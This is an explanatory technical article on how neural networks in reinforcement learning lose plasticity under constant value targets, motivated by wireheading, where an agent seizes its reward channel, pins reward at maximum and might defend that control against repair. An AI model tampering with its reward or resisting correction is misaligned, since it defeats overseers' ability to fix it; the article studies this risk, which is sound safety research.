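# Plasticity loss in neural networks trained on constant reward targets

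## Rewards that never change and the meaning of plasticity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and designers choose it so that high totals go with the behaviour they want. Most agents today store what they have learned in neural networks. Since about 2020, researchers have documented that after long training, especially on targets that keep shifting, many of these networks fit new targets more slowly or less accurately than a new network of the same design would. This is usually called plasticity loss.

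A target is the number a network is trained to output for a given input. Targets usually differ between inputs, and the network learns by fitting those differences. But if an agent gains control of its own reward and holds it at the maximum on every step, its networks end up training on the same target for every input, perhaps for a very long time. Does this leave the networks less able to learn something new than they were before the reward stopped varying? If so, would the damage keep the agent from defending its control over the reward? An argument that such an agent is safe requires that it would.

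### Learning from one's own estimates

An agent's *state* is its situation at a given step, such as a chess position or a video-game screen. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Because an action may pay off only much later, most agents also estimate the *value* of a state, meaning the total reward to expect from there onward under the current policy. Later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

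V(s) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

An action-value, Q(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and then follows its policy. With good action-values, the agent can use a simple policy of taking the action with the highest one.

Waiting for all those rewards to arrive would be slow, and a task without an end never delivers the whole sum. So most agents of this type take a shortcut. If the estimates are right, the value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, and the gap between the two sides is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

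TD error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent's estimate for its current state is 10. It receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state with an estimate of 12. The TD error is 1 + 11.88 − 10 = 2.88, and training raises the estimate for the earlier state by a fraction of that error. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther et al., 2024) uses the standard name for such methods, *bootstrapping*, because they correct one estimate using another.

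With bootstrapping, the target r + γV(s′) contains the network's own output, so it shifts whenever the network learns. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, point out that this happens even if the policy and the inputs stay the same. Agents usually counter the resulting instability with two devices, both part of the 2015 deep Q-network algorithm (DQN). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes them, a *replay buffer* stores past experience, from which training draws examples at random, and a *target network* is a second copy of the network that supplies V(s′). The algorithm *refreshes* the target network by copying the current weights into it at fixed intervals, and leaves it unchanged in between. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches both devices and presents the target network as a delayed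 copy that slows the drift of the targets.

The network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs plus a constant (its bias), then applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the *ReLU*, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the network's *features*, and the value estimate is a weighted sum of them, usually plus another bias. Training works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error (the gradient) and adjusting the weight accordingly. A ReLU unit with a negative sum has a gradient of zero, so training does not adjust its incoming weights for that input.

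### Wireheading and the pinned reward

*Wireheading* means getting reward by controlling the reward channel, the physical or software path by which reward reaches the learner, instead of by doing the task. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, traces the word to experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, and some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the standard illustration for artificial agents, a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program tries to win, but a sufficiently capable one could alter its sensors to always report 1.

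Everitt and Hutter separate the reward that the judge hands out from the reward that the agent observes, and use a "delusion function" to convert the first into the second. The function changes nothing when the channel is working properly, but if the channel has been captured, it may return the same number whatever the judge hands out. With a *pinned reward*, that number is the maximum and the capture lasts for every step from then on, whereas Everitt and Hutter's model has only one step. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of idealised agents, implements a pinned reward in a small grid, where one tile lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶.

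Wireheading gives an agent a constant maximum reward only if the reward available through the tampered channel does not run out. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in a small grid world three artificial "needs" that grew over time, a reward for relieving them, and an action that reset all three to zero. This action tampers with the reward channel, but its first use at the start of an episode earns 0.75, an immediate second use earns nothing, and no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 per episode from the needs.

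Where it does, the constant target follows in two steps. The true value of every state becomes the same, because the same rewards follow from everywhere. With a reward of 1 per step it is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

or 100 when γ is 0.99. Every action has this value too, so the agent has no reason in its estimates to prefer one over another. The estimates take longer to get there than the rewards do, though. An agent that learned a task before it captured the channel still has estimates that differ between states, say 60 for a good position and 20 for a bad one, and bootstrapping carries those differences into the new targets. Each refresh shrinks an inherited gap by at least the factor γ. The gap of 40 is therefore no larger than about 15 after 100 refreshes and 0.4 after 460.

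The target varies in tasks that end. The last step of an episode has no next state, so its target is just the reward, 1, and steps near the end have targets between 1 and the constant value. The target is strictly constant only if the experience contains no endings or the algorithm treats endings as ordinary steps.

### Climb, plateau and drop

A run with a constant reward has three phases. In the *climb*, the value estimates rise towards their ceiling. If the estimates start at 0 and the network fits each new target exactly before the next refresh, the target is 1 after the first refresh, 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 after the second, 2.97 after the third, and 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ) after k refreshes.

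| Refreshes | Value estimate | Remaining TD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 |
| 460 | 99.0 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 99.996 | 0.00004 |

With a refresh every 10,000 training steps, the estimate reaches 99 after about 4.6 million steps. The discount factor determines both the ceiling and how long the estimate takes to approach it. At γ = 0.9, the ceiling is 10 and the estimate is within one per cent of it after 44 refreshes. At γ = 0.999, the ceiling is 1,000 and getting within one per cent takes about 4,600 refreshes.

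On the *plateau*, the estimates stay at the ceiling and the TD error is close to zero. Training continues, however, because a real network never fits its target perfectly. The optimiser keeps adjusting the weights in response to the small errors that remain, possibly for far longer than the climb lasted.

The *drop* begins when the reward changes, for instance because someone repairs the channel. If the reward falls from 1 to 0, the first new target is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the value estimates have to come down one refresh at a time even though the reward changes at once. A repaired channel also gives different rewards for different behaviour, so the network's outputs have to differ between states again.

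It is not obvious in advance whether the climb or the plateau should cause plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues' 2023 paper reports that the loss appears most reliably when the relation between inputs and targets changes over time. The climb fits that description only mildly, since the target moves by at most 1 per refresh and by the same amount for all inputs. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed abrupt task changes, and finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. That is some reason to expect less plasticity loss from the climb than from a long series of unrelated tasks. Targets barely change during the plateau, so most of the evidence on shifting targets does not directly apply to it.

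### Plasticity as a measurable quantity

In loose usage plasticity is the ability to learn new things. To turn this into a number, Lyle and colleagues give the network a set of *probe tasks*, new and randomly made fitting problems, and see how far a fixed amount of training gets it. Their 2023 formula is

P(θₜ) = b − E(ℓ(θₜ*)), with θₜ* = O(θₜ, ℓ)

Here θₜ is the network's weights at time t, and ℓ is the loss (the average squared error) on one probe task. The optimiser O starts from θₜ, trains on the probe task for a fixed number of steps and ends at the weights θₜ*. E averages the final loss over many probe tasks. The baseline b is the loss of some simple reference answer. For fitting problems the paper uses the variance of the targets, which is the loss from giving the same best number for every input. A plasticity of zero thus means that the trained network does no better on average than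 one constant answer.

The loss of plasticity over a run is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), the current score minus the score of the starting weights. The baseline b cancels out in this subtraction. In a made-up example, b is 0.5, and a probe task leaves a fresh network with a loss of 0.05 and a long-trained one with a loss of 0.35. Their plasticities are 0.45 and 0.15, so the change is −0.30.

The probe tasks in that paper take their inputs from the agent's replay buffer. Their targets come from a second, randomly initialised network, whose output the researchers multiply by 100,000 and pass through a sine function. The targets are then close to random noise over the inputs, so no network benefits from having trained on a similar task. Each network trains on the probe task for 2,000 steps with the agent's optimiser.

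The researchers centre the probe targets on the network's current average output so as not to favour fresh networks, whose outputs are near zero. This matters a lot for pinned rewards, because a network trained for millions of steps on a constant target of 100 gets probe targets around 100. The score therefore measures whether the network can learn to give different outputs for different inputs, but not how hard it is to bring all its outputs down from 100, which it would also have to do if the reward dropped.

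In April 2026 Klein and colleagues revised their survey, which proposes a unified definition to cover the several in use. Without the indices it reads

loss of plasticity = c(O(θ′)) − c(O(θ_init))

where c is the loss on the newest task, θ′ the present weights and θ_init a set of fresh random ones, both trained on that task with the same optimiser. The definition allows for an intervention on the weights before training starts, such as resetting dead units, and lets both the data and the loss function change from task to task. A positive result means that the used network does worse than a new one. On the made-up numbers above it gives 0.35 − 0.05 = +0.30, the same quantity with the opposite sign.

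The two formulas agree when the agent's training began from random weights. For a wireheaded agent, the weights just before the capture are a third natural baseline. Suppose those weights had learned a useful task and could pick up related tasks faster than a fresh network. A long plateau might wipe out that advantage and still leave the network no worse than new. Under Klein and colleagues' definition, this would count as no loss, although the agent would relearn more slowly than before the capture. Both the fresh network and the pre-capture weights are valid baselines, and an experiment on pinned rewards ought to report both comparisons.

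The result also depends on the training budget. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) used an earlier version of the measure with 50,000 steps per probe task, 25 times the later budget. A network that can still learn, but slowly, could pass the long test and fail the short one. Both versions measure only the loss on the training inputs. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the 2023 formulation, and notes that other researchers have found similar damage to generalisation, meaning performance on inputs outside the training data.

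*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) defines plasticity as the expected fraction of the avoidable loss that training eliminates within a given budget. This definition has advantages, such as ignoring errors that no setting of the weights could remove, but it can mislead when the old target was a constant. Suppose a network outputs 100 for every input and is then trained on varied targets around 0 with a variance of 0.5. Its starting loss is about 10,000.5. If training only shifts the output bias so that the network outputs 0 everywhere, the loss falls to 0.5 and the score is a nearly perfect 0.99995, even though the network still cannot tell any two inputs apart. Centred probe targets, as in the 2023 procedure, avoid this problem.

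Estimating plasticity from a network's internal properties, such as the number of inactive units, would take less computation than running probe tasks. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews such diagnostics and reports several studies in which they did not fully explain how well a network would train. Internal properties are useful for working out a mechanism, but probe tasks remain the more direct evidence of plasticity.

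Plasticity can also describe a whole agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define it as the amount of influence an agent's observations have on its actions, measured in units of information. A constant reward carries no information, so if the reward were the only changing signal in an environment, fixing it would immediately reduce this kind of plasticity to zero, even with the network's weights unchanged. Below, plasticity means how well a network can fit new targets from its current weights within a fixed budget.

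### Four conditions that resemble lost plasticity

Rosseau and colleagues distinguish *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a second task ruins performance on the first, from loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new tasks. Either can occur without the other. A wireheaded agent might forget chess entirely while its reward is constant and then relearn it as fast as any beginner, or it might still play chess but be unable to learn anything else.

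A network may also fail because no setting of its weights would give the right outputs. Rosseau and colleagues therefore split the total error into an *approximation gap*, which comes from the limits of the architecture, and a *plasticity gap*, the remainder, which training could in principle close. A constant reward does not change the architecture, so any harm it does must be in the plasticity gap. Large networks can have a plasticity gap too. Lyle and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network with a billion parameters that could represent a rich class of functions, but that gradient descent cannot train because all its units have saturated.

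On the plateau, the network has nothing left to learn, so the TD error and the updates are near zero and the weights hardly move. This lack of movement does not show that the network has lost plasticity. Branchi (2026) argues in *A theory of plasticity*, which concerns biological systems, that a system can be plastic without taking any of the many alternatives open to it. A low loss can also hide a complete inability to learn. For example, a network that can output only 100 has zero TD error when the constant reward makes 100 the correct value. Lyle and colleagues saw the equivalent problem in 2022 with a network stuck at zero in a game that almost never gives rewards, so they chose probe targets that do not depend on the network's own weights.

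*Failure to explore* is the hardest to tell apart by watching behaviour. An agent that never tries the rewarding action gathers no data to learn from, however adaptable its networks. Such a failure can be nearly complete, as in one of Metoyer's grid-world tasks, where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the tampering action and in 2 of 80 with it. On every layout that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more reward than any behaviour that left the task unsolved. The behaviour that earned the most reward was to tamper once or twice per episode and still reach the goal, yet the agents' policies stayed close to random. Metoyer measured behaviour (tasks solved, buttons pressed), so the result does not establish that the networks had lost the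 ability to fit new targets.

Poor learning can also be mistaken for poor exploration. Rewards in the video game Montezuma's Revenge are so rare that researchers long used the game to test exploration. In 2022, Lyle and colleagues considerably improved agents' scores on it without any special exploration method, only by adding a training term that kept the network's features close to their initial values. At least part of the apparent exploration problem was therefore a learning problem. Probe tasks avoid this ambiguity by supplying the data themselves.

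### Two networks that both output zero

The 2022 paper describes a thought experiment that can test any definition of plasticity. Two networks output zero for every input. In the first, the final layer's weights are all zero, but the features feeding into it vary from input to input. In the second, every ReLU unit in the last hidden layer has a negative sum for every input, so all the features are zero and the final weights have no effect on the output.

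The two networks compute the same function. Both are then trained on a new target. The gradient for a final-layer weight is the error times the feature that the weight multiplies. In the zero-weight network the features are non-zero, so the final weights start changing on the first step. The hidden layers receive no gradient on that step, because it has to pass back through final weights that are still zero, but they learn from the second step onward.

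In the dead-unit network, the same product is the error times zero, so the output weights get no gradient. The hidden weights get none either, because a ReLU with a negative sum blocks the gradient. Only the output bias, if there is one, can still change, and it shifts the output for all inputs by the same amount.

Suppose there are two inputs, with new targets of +1 and −1, and each activates its own feature in the zero-weight network with a strength of 1. With a suitable learning rate, and the hidden layers frozen for simplicity, every step halves the remaining error, so after ten steps it is below a thousandth. In the dead-unit network, the two inputs produce equal and opposite gradients on the bias, so the bias stays at zero and the loss stays at 1, which is also the variance of the targets. By the 2023 formula, the zero-weight network has a plasticity of almost 1 after ten steps, while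 the dead-unit network has a plasticity of 0 however long it trains.

Real networks seldom reach either extreme. Units may be silent for most inputs and active for a few, and a unit that is dead on everything in the replay buffer can become active when the agent meets an input unlike those stored there. But the comparison also applies to pinned rewards if both networks are given an output bias of 100. Each then fits the plateau perfectly, with a TD error of zero, so neither the loss nor the value estimates would show which of the two an agent has. A network whose features are active but nearly identical for every input falls between the two. Researchers track this condition with feature rank, the number of independent directions in which the features differ between inputs.

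## How a constant target makes different situations look alike to the network

To measure feature rank, Lyle and colleagues (2022) run a sample of states through the network and put the features in a matrix, with one row per state and one column per feature. They divide the matrix by the square root of the number of states and compute its singular values, which measure how far the features extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The feature rank is the number of singular values above a small cutoff (0.01 in the Atari experiments). It roughly indicates how easily the network could learn to tell the states apart by training only its final layer.

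The feature rank counts any vector that all states share. A network that gives every state the same non-zero features therefore has a rank of 1, although its final layer cannot tell any two states apart. Subtracting the average feature vector first would give a rank of 0. Some researchers instead use the effective rank, which Klein and colleagues define as the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up a chosen share of the total. This measure can miss features that are shrinking to nothing. If singular values of 10, 6 and 4 all shrink by a factor of 10,000, the effective rank (with a share of 90 per cent) stays at 3, while the feature rank falls from 3 to 0.

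### A model agent that receives no reward

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) proves a theorem about how features change during bootstrapping, and the 2022 paper applies it to agents that never find a reward. The model agent has one table of features, Φ, and many output heads. Each head estimates a state's value as its own weighted sum of the shared features, and all heads learn from the same rewards.

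The theorem holds under strong assumptions. There are infinitely many heads, their random starting weights stay fixed, and only the features learn. Learning runs in continuous time and updates every state at once. There are no hidden layers, so training can change the features of one state without affecting those of another.

With zero reward, the features then follow

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

where P is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the current policy, and I is the identity matrix. In words, the features of each state move towards γ times the average features of the states that come next. The averaging evens out the differences between connected states, and the factor γ shrinks whatever is left. In the limit, the features of every state are zero, and so is the feature rank (Corollary 1 of the 2022 paper).

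### From zero to a constant reward

Neither paper analyzes a constant reward c above zero, but the result follows from equation 19 of the 2022 paper and depends on how the model keeps the combined effect of infinitely many heads finite.

Dividing the learning rate by the number of heads is one way to make the features shrink to zero whatever the reward is. The heads' starting weights are as often negative as positive, so their responses to the reward cancel out in the average.

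The other way is to leave the learning rate alone and give the heads small starting weights, with a variance of one over the number of heads. The reward then has a lasting effect, and the features approach

(I − γP)⁻¹Rεᵀ

Here R lists the average reward in each state, and ε is a random vector with one entry per feature. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the true value of each state, so each state's vector is ε multiplied by that state's value. If the reward is c in every state, every value is c/(1 − γ). All states then get the same vector, ε × c/(1 − γ), and the feature rank is one.

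In this model, an ordinary reward also leads to a rank of one, but the vectors differ in length, so a final layer can still tell a good state from a bad one. With a constant reward, even the lengths are the same, and the final layer can't tell the states apart.

Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, with a 0.9 chance of staying put and a 0.1 chance of switching at each step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The features split into a part that A and B share (their average) and the difference between them. Multiplying by the transition matrix P leaves the shared part unchanged and multiplies the difference by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The difference therefore decays at a rate of 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.208, while the shared part approaches its final value at a rate of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

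| Time | Difference remaining | Shared part: share of its path covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 35% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 100 | below 0.000001% | 63% |
| 460 | practically none | 99% |

Suppose a feature starts at 3 in state A and 1 in state B, c is 1, and the feature's entry in ε is 1, so the feature moves toward 100 in both states. At time 20 the feature is 19.78 in A and 19.75 in B, so the two states are nearly indistinguishable while the value is still early in its climb.

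How quickly this happens depends on how easily the agent moves between the states. With a 0.999 chance of staying put, the difference decays at a rate of only 0.012, and 79 per cent of it is left at time 20. It can never decay more slowly than the shared part settles, however, so in this model no difference survives much beyond the end of the climb. (Time here means learning rate multiplied by training steps, so the figures do not translate directly into step counts for a real agent.)

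The assumption of fixed weights is harder to accept for a constant target of 100 than for a target of zero. When the target is zero, features of zero make every head output the target. No set of features can make infinitely many heads with different random weights all output 100, so the shared feature vector is a compromise that leaves every head with a large error. A real network also adjusts its final layer, which brings the error close to zero. Lyle and Rowland let the heads learn in a small grid world with four rooms, using 10 features and 20 heads. The features first formed smooth patterns across the rooms but later settled on patterns that varied sharply from place to place, which is not what the theorem predicts for fixed weights.

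The 2022 paper concludes, more cautiously, that a zero target pushes the features to zero along the directions that the output weights use. A difference between two states in any other direction doesn't affect the output, so it causes no error for training to correct. If a network has 512 features and a single output, training on a constant target may remove the differences along one direction and leave those along the other 511. An agent with many heads, all learning the same constant, should lose far more of these differences.

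### Collapse in Atari games

The 2022 experiments by Lyle and colleagues fit that expectation. They trained three agents on Atari games for 200 million frames, with three runs of each agent on each game, and measured feature rank on 5,000 states from the replay buffer. The first agent was a double DQN, an improved version of DQN. The second was QR-DQN, which needs many output heads because it estimates the whole distribution of possible future rewards. The third was a double DQN that also had to predict randomly generated rewards.

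Feature rank was higher in Pong, which gives a reward after every rally, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where the target stays close to zero for most of the run. The researchers saw feature rank decline consistently only in games with rare rewards, and the collapse was most severe in QR-DQN.

The double DQN with the extra prediction task is a better test than a comparison of two games, which differ in much besides their rewards. It plays the same game as the plain agent, and only its training targets are richer. In Montezuma's Revenge, it had a higher feature rank than the plain agent and scored more. Lyle and Rowland had predicted this the year before. In their model, heads that learn to predict many different random rewards keep the features from collapsing even if the real reward is always zero.

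The researchers also removed the penalty for losing a rally from Pong, so the agent got a reward only when it scored. In one unlucky run the features collapsed, and the agent started to learn the game only after the features recovered. This is a single run, but it shows that collapse can accompany a long failure to learn and is not always permanent.

Feature rank also falls in games with frequent rewards. In the 2022 paper, a Rainbow agent, which combines several improvements to DQN, lost feature rank after the first 10 million frames in most of the 57 Atari games. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) reports a steady decline for an unmodified agent on BeamRider, Asterix and DemonAttack, where points come regularly. So a falling rank alone does not show that an agent's targets have stopped varying.

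How much a low feature rank harms performance is less certain now than it seemed in 2022. In games where Rainbow played worse than humans, Lyle and colleagues found that low-rank agents mostly scored less than half of the human average. They concluded that a sufficiently high rank appears to be necessary for progress. Klein and colleagues, reviewing later work on agents that learn from a fixed dataset, report that the link between effective rank and performance depends on settings such as the learning rate and the activation function. Only a collapse to a very small rank was a reliable sign that an agent had failed to fit its data.

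In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic, which uses value networks called critics, and made 16 training updates per environment step. On the running task HalfCheetah, the critics lost much of their effective rank, and more than three quarters of their units were dormant, meaning almost silent compared with the rest of the layer. This collapse did not stop learning, since the robots' scores rose through the full 60,000 steps. It may still have hurt performance, because runs with periodic critic resets did better in all six paired comparisons.

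HalfCheetah's rewards vary from step to step, though, and for Bu and colleagues to count a critic as collapsed, its rank need only fall below 60 per cent of its peak, along with widespread dormancy. Such a critic may still have many directions left. A critic trained on a constant target may have none, and their runs don't show that a critic could learn from that state.

### A constant stage in image training

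Lyle and colleagues also ran a supervised experiment with an explicitly constant target. They trained a network in stages on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, keeping its weights from one stage to the next. In the first stage, the target was 0 for every image. In the second, it was 1 for images of the digit 0 and 0 for all others. In the third, it was 1 for images of the digits 0 and 1, and each later stage added the next digit.

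In small networks, the error at the end of a stage grew over the series. It grew more slowly in wider and deeper networks, and the largest network got better at fitting new targets. In the main MNIST experiment, which used random targets, networks with about a million parameters for the thousand images also kept their ability to fit new targets. An agent with a million stored experiences would need a billion parameters to match that ratio, although the paper does not establish that the ratio is what protects a network.

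The increase in small networks is weak evidence about constant targets in particular, because later stages are harder to fit. A network that always gives the average answer has an error of 0.09 when one image in ten has a target of 1, and 0.25 when half of them do. The published curves also combine the effect of the all-zero stage with that of every later change. A comparison with networks that skipped the first stage would separate the two and would take little compute.

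### Holding the features near their starting point

Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR) is the training term that raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge in the 2022 paper. It adds extra output heads to the features, ten in the main experiments, and records their outputs for each input before training begins. During training, a penalty pulls the heads towards 100 times their original outputs. Those outputs differ from state to state, so the features have to keep differing too, whatever the reward.

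InFeR improved Rainbow's overall result across the 57 Atari games, with most of the gain in games where Rainbow was well below human level. It helped double DQN only slightly on average, but in Montezuma's Revenge, double DQN with InFeR overtook Rainbow without InFeR during the last 40 million frames. InFeR slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids and Jamesbond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage, and in some games eliminated or reversed it, which suggests that InFeR's penalty had been using capacity the smaller network needed.

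InFeR's benefit seems to come from the penalty's effect on all the layers below the final one, not just from keeping some random features available. When the researchers attached the features of an untrained network to Rainbow's own, the agent did no better than before. InFeR has not been tested with a reward held at its maximum, but its penalty does not involve the reward, so a constant reward would not weaken the penalty.

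### What moves the weights once the error is zero

In the theorem, the heads' errors drive the features to complete collapse. In a real network, the errors may vanish long before that. Lyle and Rowland point out that an agent that receives few rewards can learn to output roughly zero by shrinking its final weights, which stops the features from changing because the gradient reaches them through those weights. In the two-state example with one feature and one head, the difference between A and B decays at a rate of 0.208 times the square of the final weight, so the decay slows a hundredfold if that weight falls from 1 to 0.1.

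With a pinned reward, the output bias can rise to 100 while the final weights shrink, which brings the error to zero. The features then stop changing and keep whatever differences remain between them. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for ordinary regression, in a simplified model that treats the features as free variables. If nothing penalises large weights or features, infinitely many solutions fit the targets perfectly without any collapse. The features can therefore flatten further during a plateau only if something other than the error changes the weights.

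Noise in the updates can be such a force. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, analysed a value network that has many more parameters than training examples and has reached zero TD error on all of them. Many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so random disturbances can carry the weights from one to another without raising the error. According to the analysis, the weights are stable only at settings where a certain quantity is stationary, typically a low point. In its simplest form, and for the final layer alone, this quantity is the sum over all stored steps of

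|φ(s)|² − γ φ(s)·φ(s′)

where φ(s) is the feature vector of one state-action pair and φ(s′) that of the next. If two such pairs follow each other in a loop and both have feature vectors of length 1, the sum is 2 when the vectors are perpendicular and 0.02 when they are identical. Noise therefore tends to make consecutive situations look alike.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on a 1 per cent sample of stored experience from two Atari games. Under Q-learning, the product φ(s)·φ(s′) kept increasing after the average value estimate had levelled off. It stayed low when the network learned by ordinary regression, and also when it bootstrapped only from actions recorded in the data. Their analysis explains the last result, because noise mainly makes the features smaller if every next state-action pair is itself a training example. Most agents bootstrap from the action they would now choose, which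 may not be in the data, so the product can keep growing. With 1 per cent of the data, a penalty on the product, called DR3, raised one algorithm's average score across 17 Atari games from 4.0 to 16.5 and a stronger algorithm's from 43.7 to 56.9.

*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) found a related effect outside reinforcement learning, in which noisy gradients push networks towards simpler ones with vanishing or duplicate units, and more noise strengthens the effect.

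But a constant reward produces less noise than these analyses assume. Randomly sampling training examples creates noise only if different examples would move the weights differently, and once every example has zero error, none of them moves the weights at all. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise of a fixed size to their model, as random errors in the targets would. On a real plateau, the noise has to come from the small errors that remain. The Adam optimiser amplifies their effect because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so tiny gradients can still produce steps of nearly normal size.

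Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, regardless of the error. In the simplified model of Andriopoulos and colleagues, the output bias can fit a constant target alone, and any non-zero feature or final weight only adds to the penalty, so the best solution has all features at zero. They prove more generally that, for a single output, the features vanish if the product of the penalty strengths on the features and final weights exceeds the variance of the targets. A constant target has zero variance, so any amount of decay is enough. If the targets vary and the decay is mild, the features instead lie on a line, at positions that follow the targets. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), which also uses the model, stresses that it is a simplification, because real features depend on the inputs and the architecture.

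Real networks nonetheless behave much like the model when the targets vary. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained networks on six datasets, including ones for robot control, driving and estimating age from photographs. The features collapsed onto as many directions as the targets had dimensions. This happened only with weight decay, though a small amount was enough.

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in several layers below the last one, again only with enough weight decay. The collapse appeared after the training and test errors had stabilised, so a network can keep changing internally after its error levels off. In one dataset the four targets were nearly copies of one another, and the features in the collapsed layers shrank to about one direction instead of four. If this trend extends to a constant target, the collapsed layers would keep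 no information about the input, but Rangamani and Unal did not test that case.

AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in weight decay, multiplies each weight at every step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, the factor is 0.99999. At that rate, a weight that gets no gradient because the network does not need it halves roughly every 69,000 steps, and after a million steps it is about 1/22,000 of its original size.

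Differences between inputs fade even faster. In a network with three hidden layers, the input passes through three sets of shrunken weights on its way to the features, so its influence falls by a factor of e³⁰, while the biases of the last hidden layer shrink only by a factor of e¹⁰. In a unit with a positive bias, the part of the activation shared by all inputs is soon hundreds of millions of times larger than the part that varies, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the variation away. DQN and many of its descendants train without weight decay, so they would avoid this. But Klein and colleagues conclude that general regularisation methods, which include weight decay, often prevent plasticity loss better than specialised ones. Adding weight decay to help an agent cope with changing targets would therefore also make its features collapse faster when the target is constant.

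The calculation assumes that the output bias supplies the entire constant of 100. If the weights produce part of it, shrinking them lowers the output, and training corrects the resulting error by making them larger again. Those weights settle at a nonzero size, and the features they depend on do not vanish.

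## Why the size of the constant matters

A constant reward of 1 is no more informative than a constant reward of 0, but it leads to a much larger value target. With a reward of 0, the target is 0 for any discount factor γ, while with a reward of 1 it is 10, 100 or 1,000 for a γ of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. A new network's outputs are close to zero, so they are nearly correct from the start if the reward is 0. If the reward is 1, the network has to move every output a long way and hold it there. This difference depends on a scoring convention. In a task without an end, scoring behaviour from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1 doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it turns the constant reward of 1 into 0, so the target also becomes 0.

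Value estimates can also climb in ordinary Q-learning. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which training on a step with a positive reward also raises the estimate for the same action in the next state, which raises the target again. If the network replayed that one step forever, its estimate would approach r/(1 − γ), the same limit as under a pinned reward. Steps with zero reward don't cause this drift.

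### Large offsets in a task that never changes

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out to explain a puzzling result from their earlier work. A DQN agent saw an image, chose a label and received a reward of 1 if the label was right. The task is easy, but the longer the agent trained, the worse it became at fitting new targets. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the right label has a value of 100 and every wrong one 99, so the network was learning the labels plus a constant that climbs to 99. The researchers suspected that the size of this constant caused the plasticity loss, and that its change during training did not matter.

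They tested this without reinforcement learning, by giving each image a near-random target, built the same way as in the 2023 probe tasks, and adding an offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32. (The main text describes the images as MNIST digits, the appendix as 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.) They trained a separate network on each version with Adam and squared error, keeping the targets fixed. Each network then trained on new random targets with either the same offset or none.

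The network pretrained without an offset fitted the new targets best, and the final loss rose with every increase in the pretraining offset. This held for both kinds of new target. The paper plots the losses as curves, averaged over three sets of random targets, but does not list the values. Having to shift outputs from about 32 to about 0 may slow learning, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because networks that kept their old offset also learned less well.

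In another control, the researchers scaled up a smooth component of the targets that varied between images, which made the targets large without shifting their average. Pretraining on these targets did not harm later learning on targets without the smooth component. This fits *Return-based Scaling* (2021), which found that Adam neutralised much of the difference in loss scale for an agent with a single output head. The harm therefore comes from a large average, which is the only component of a constant target.

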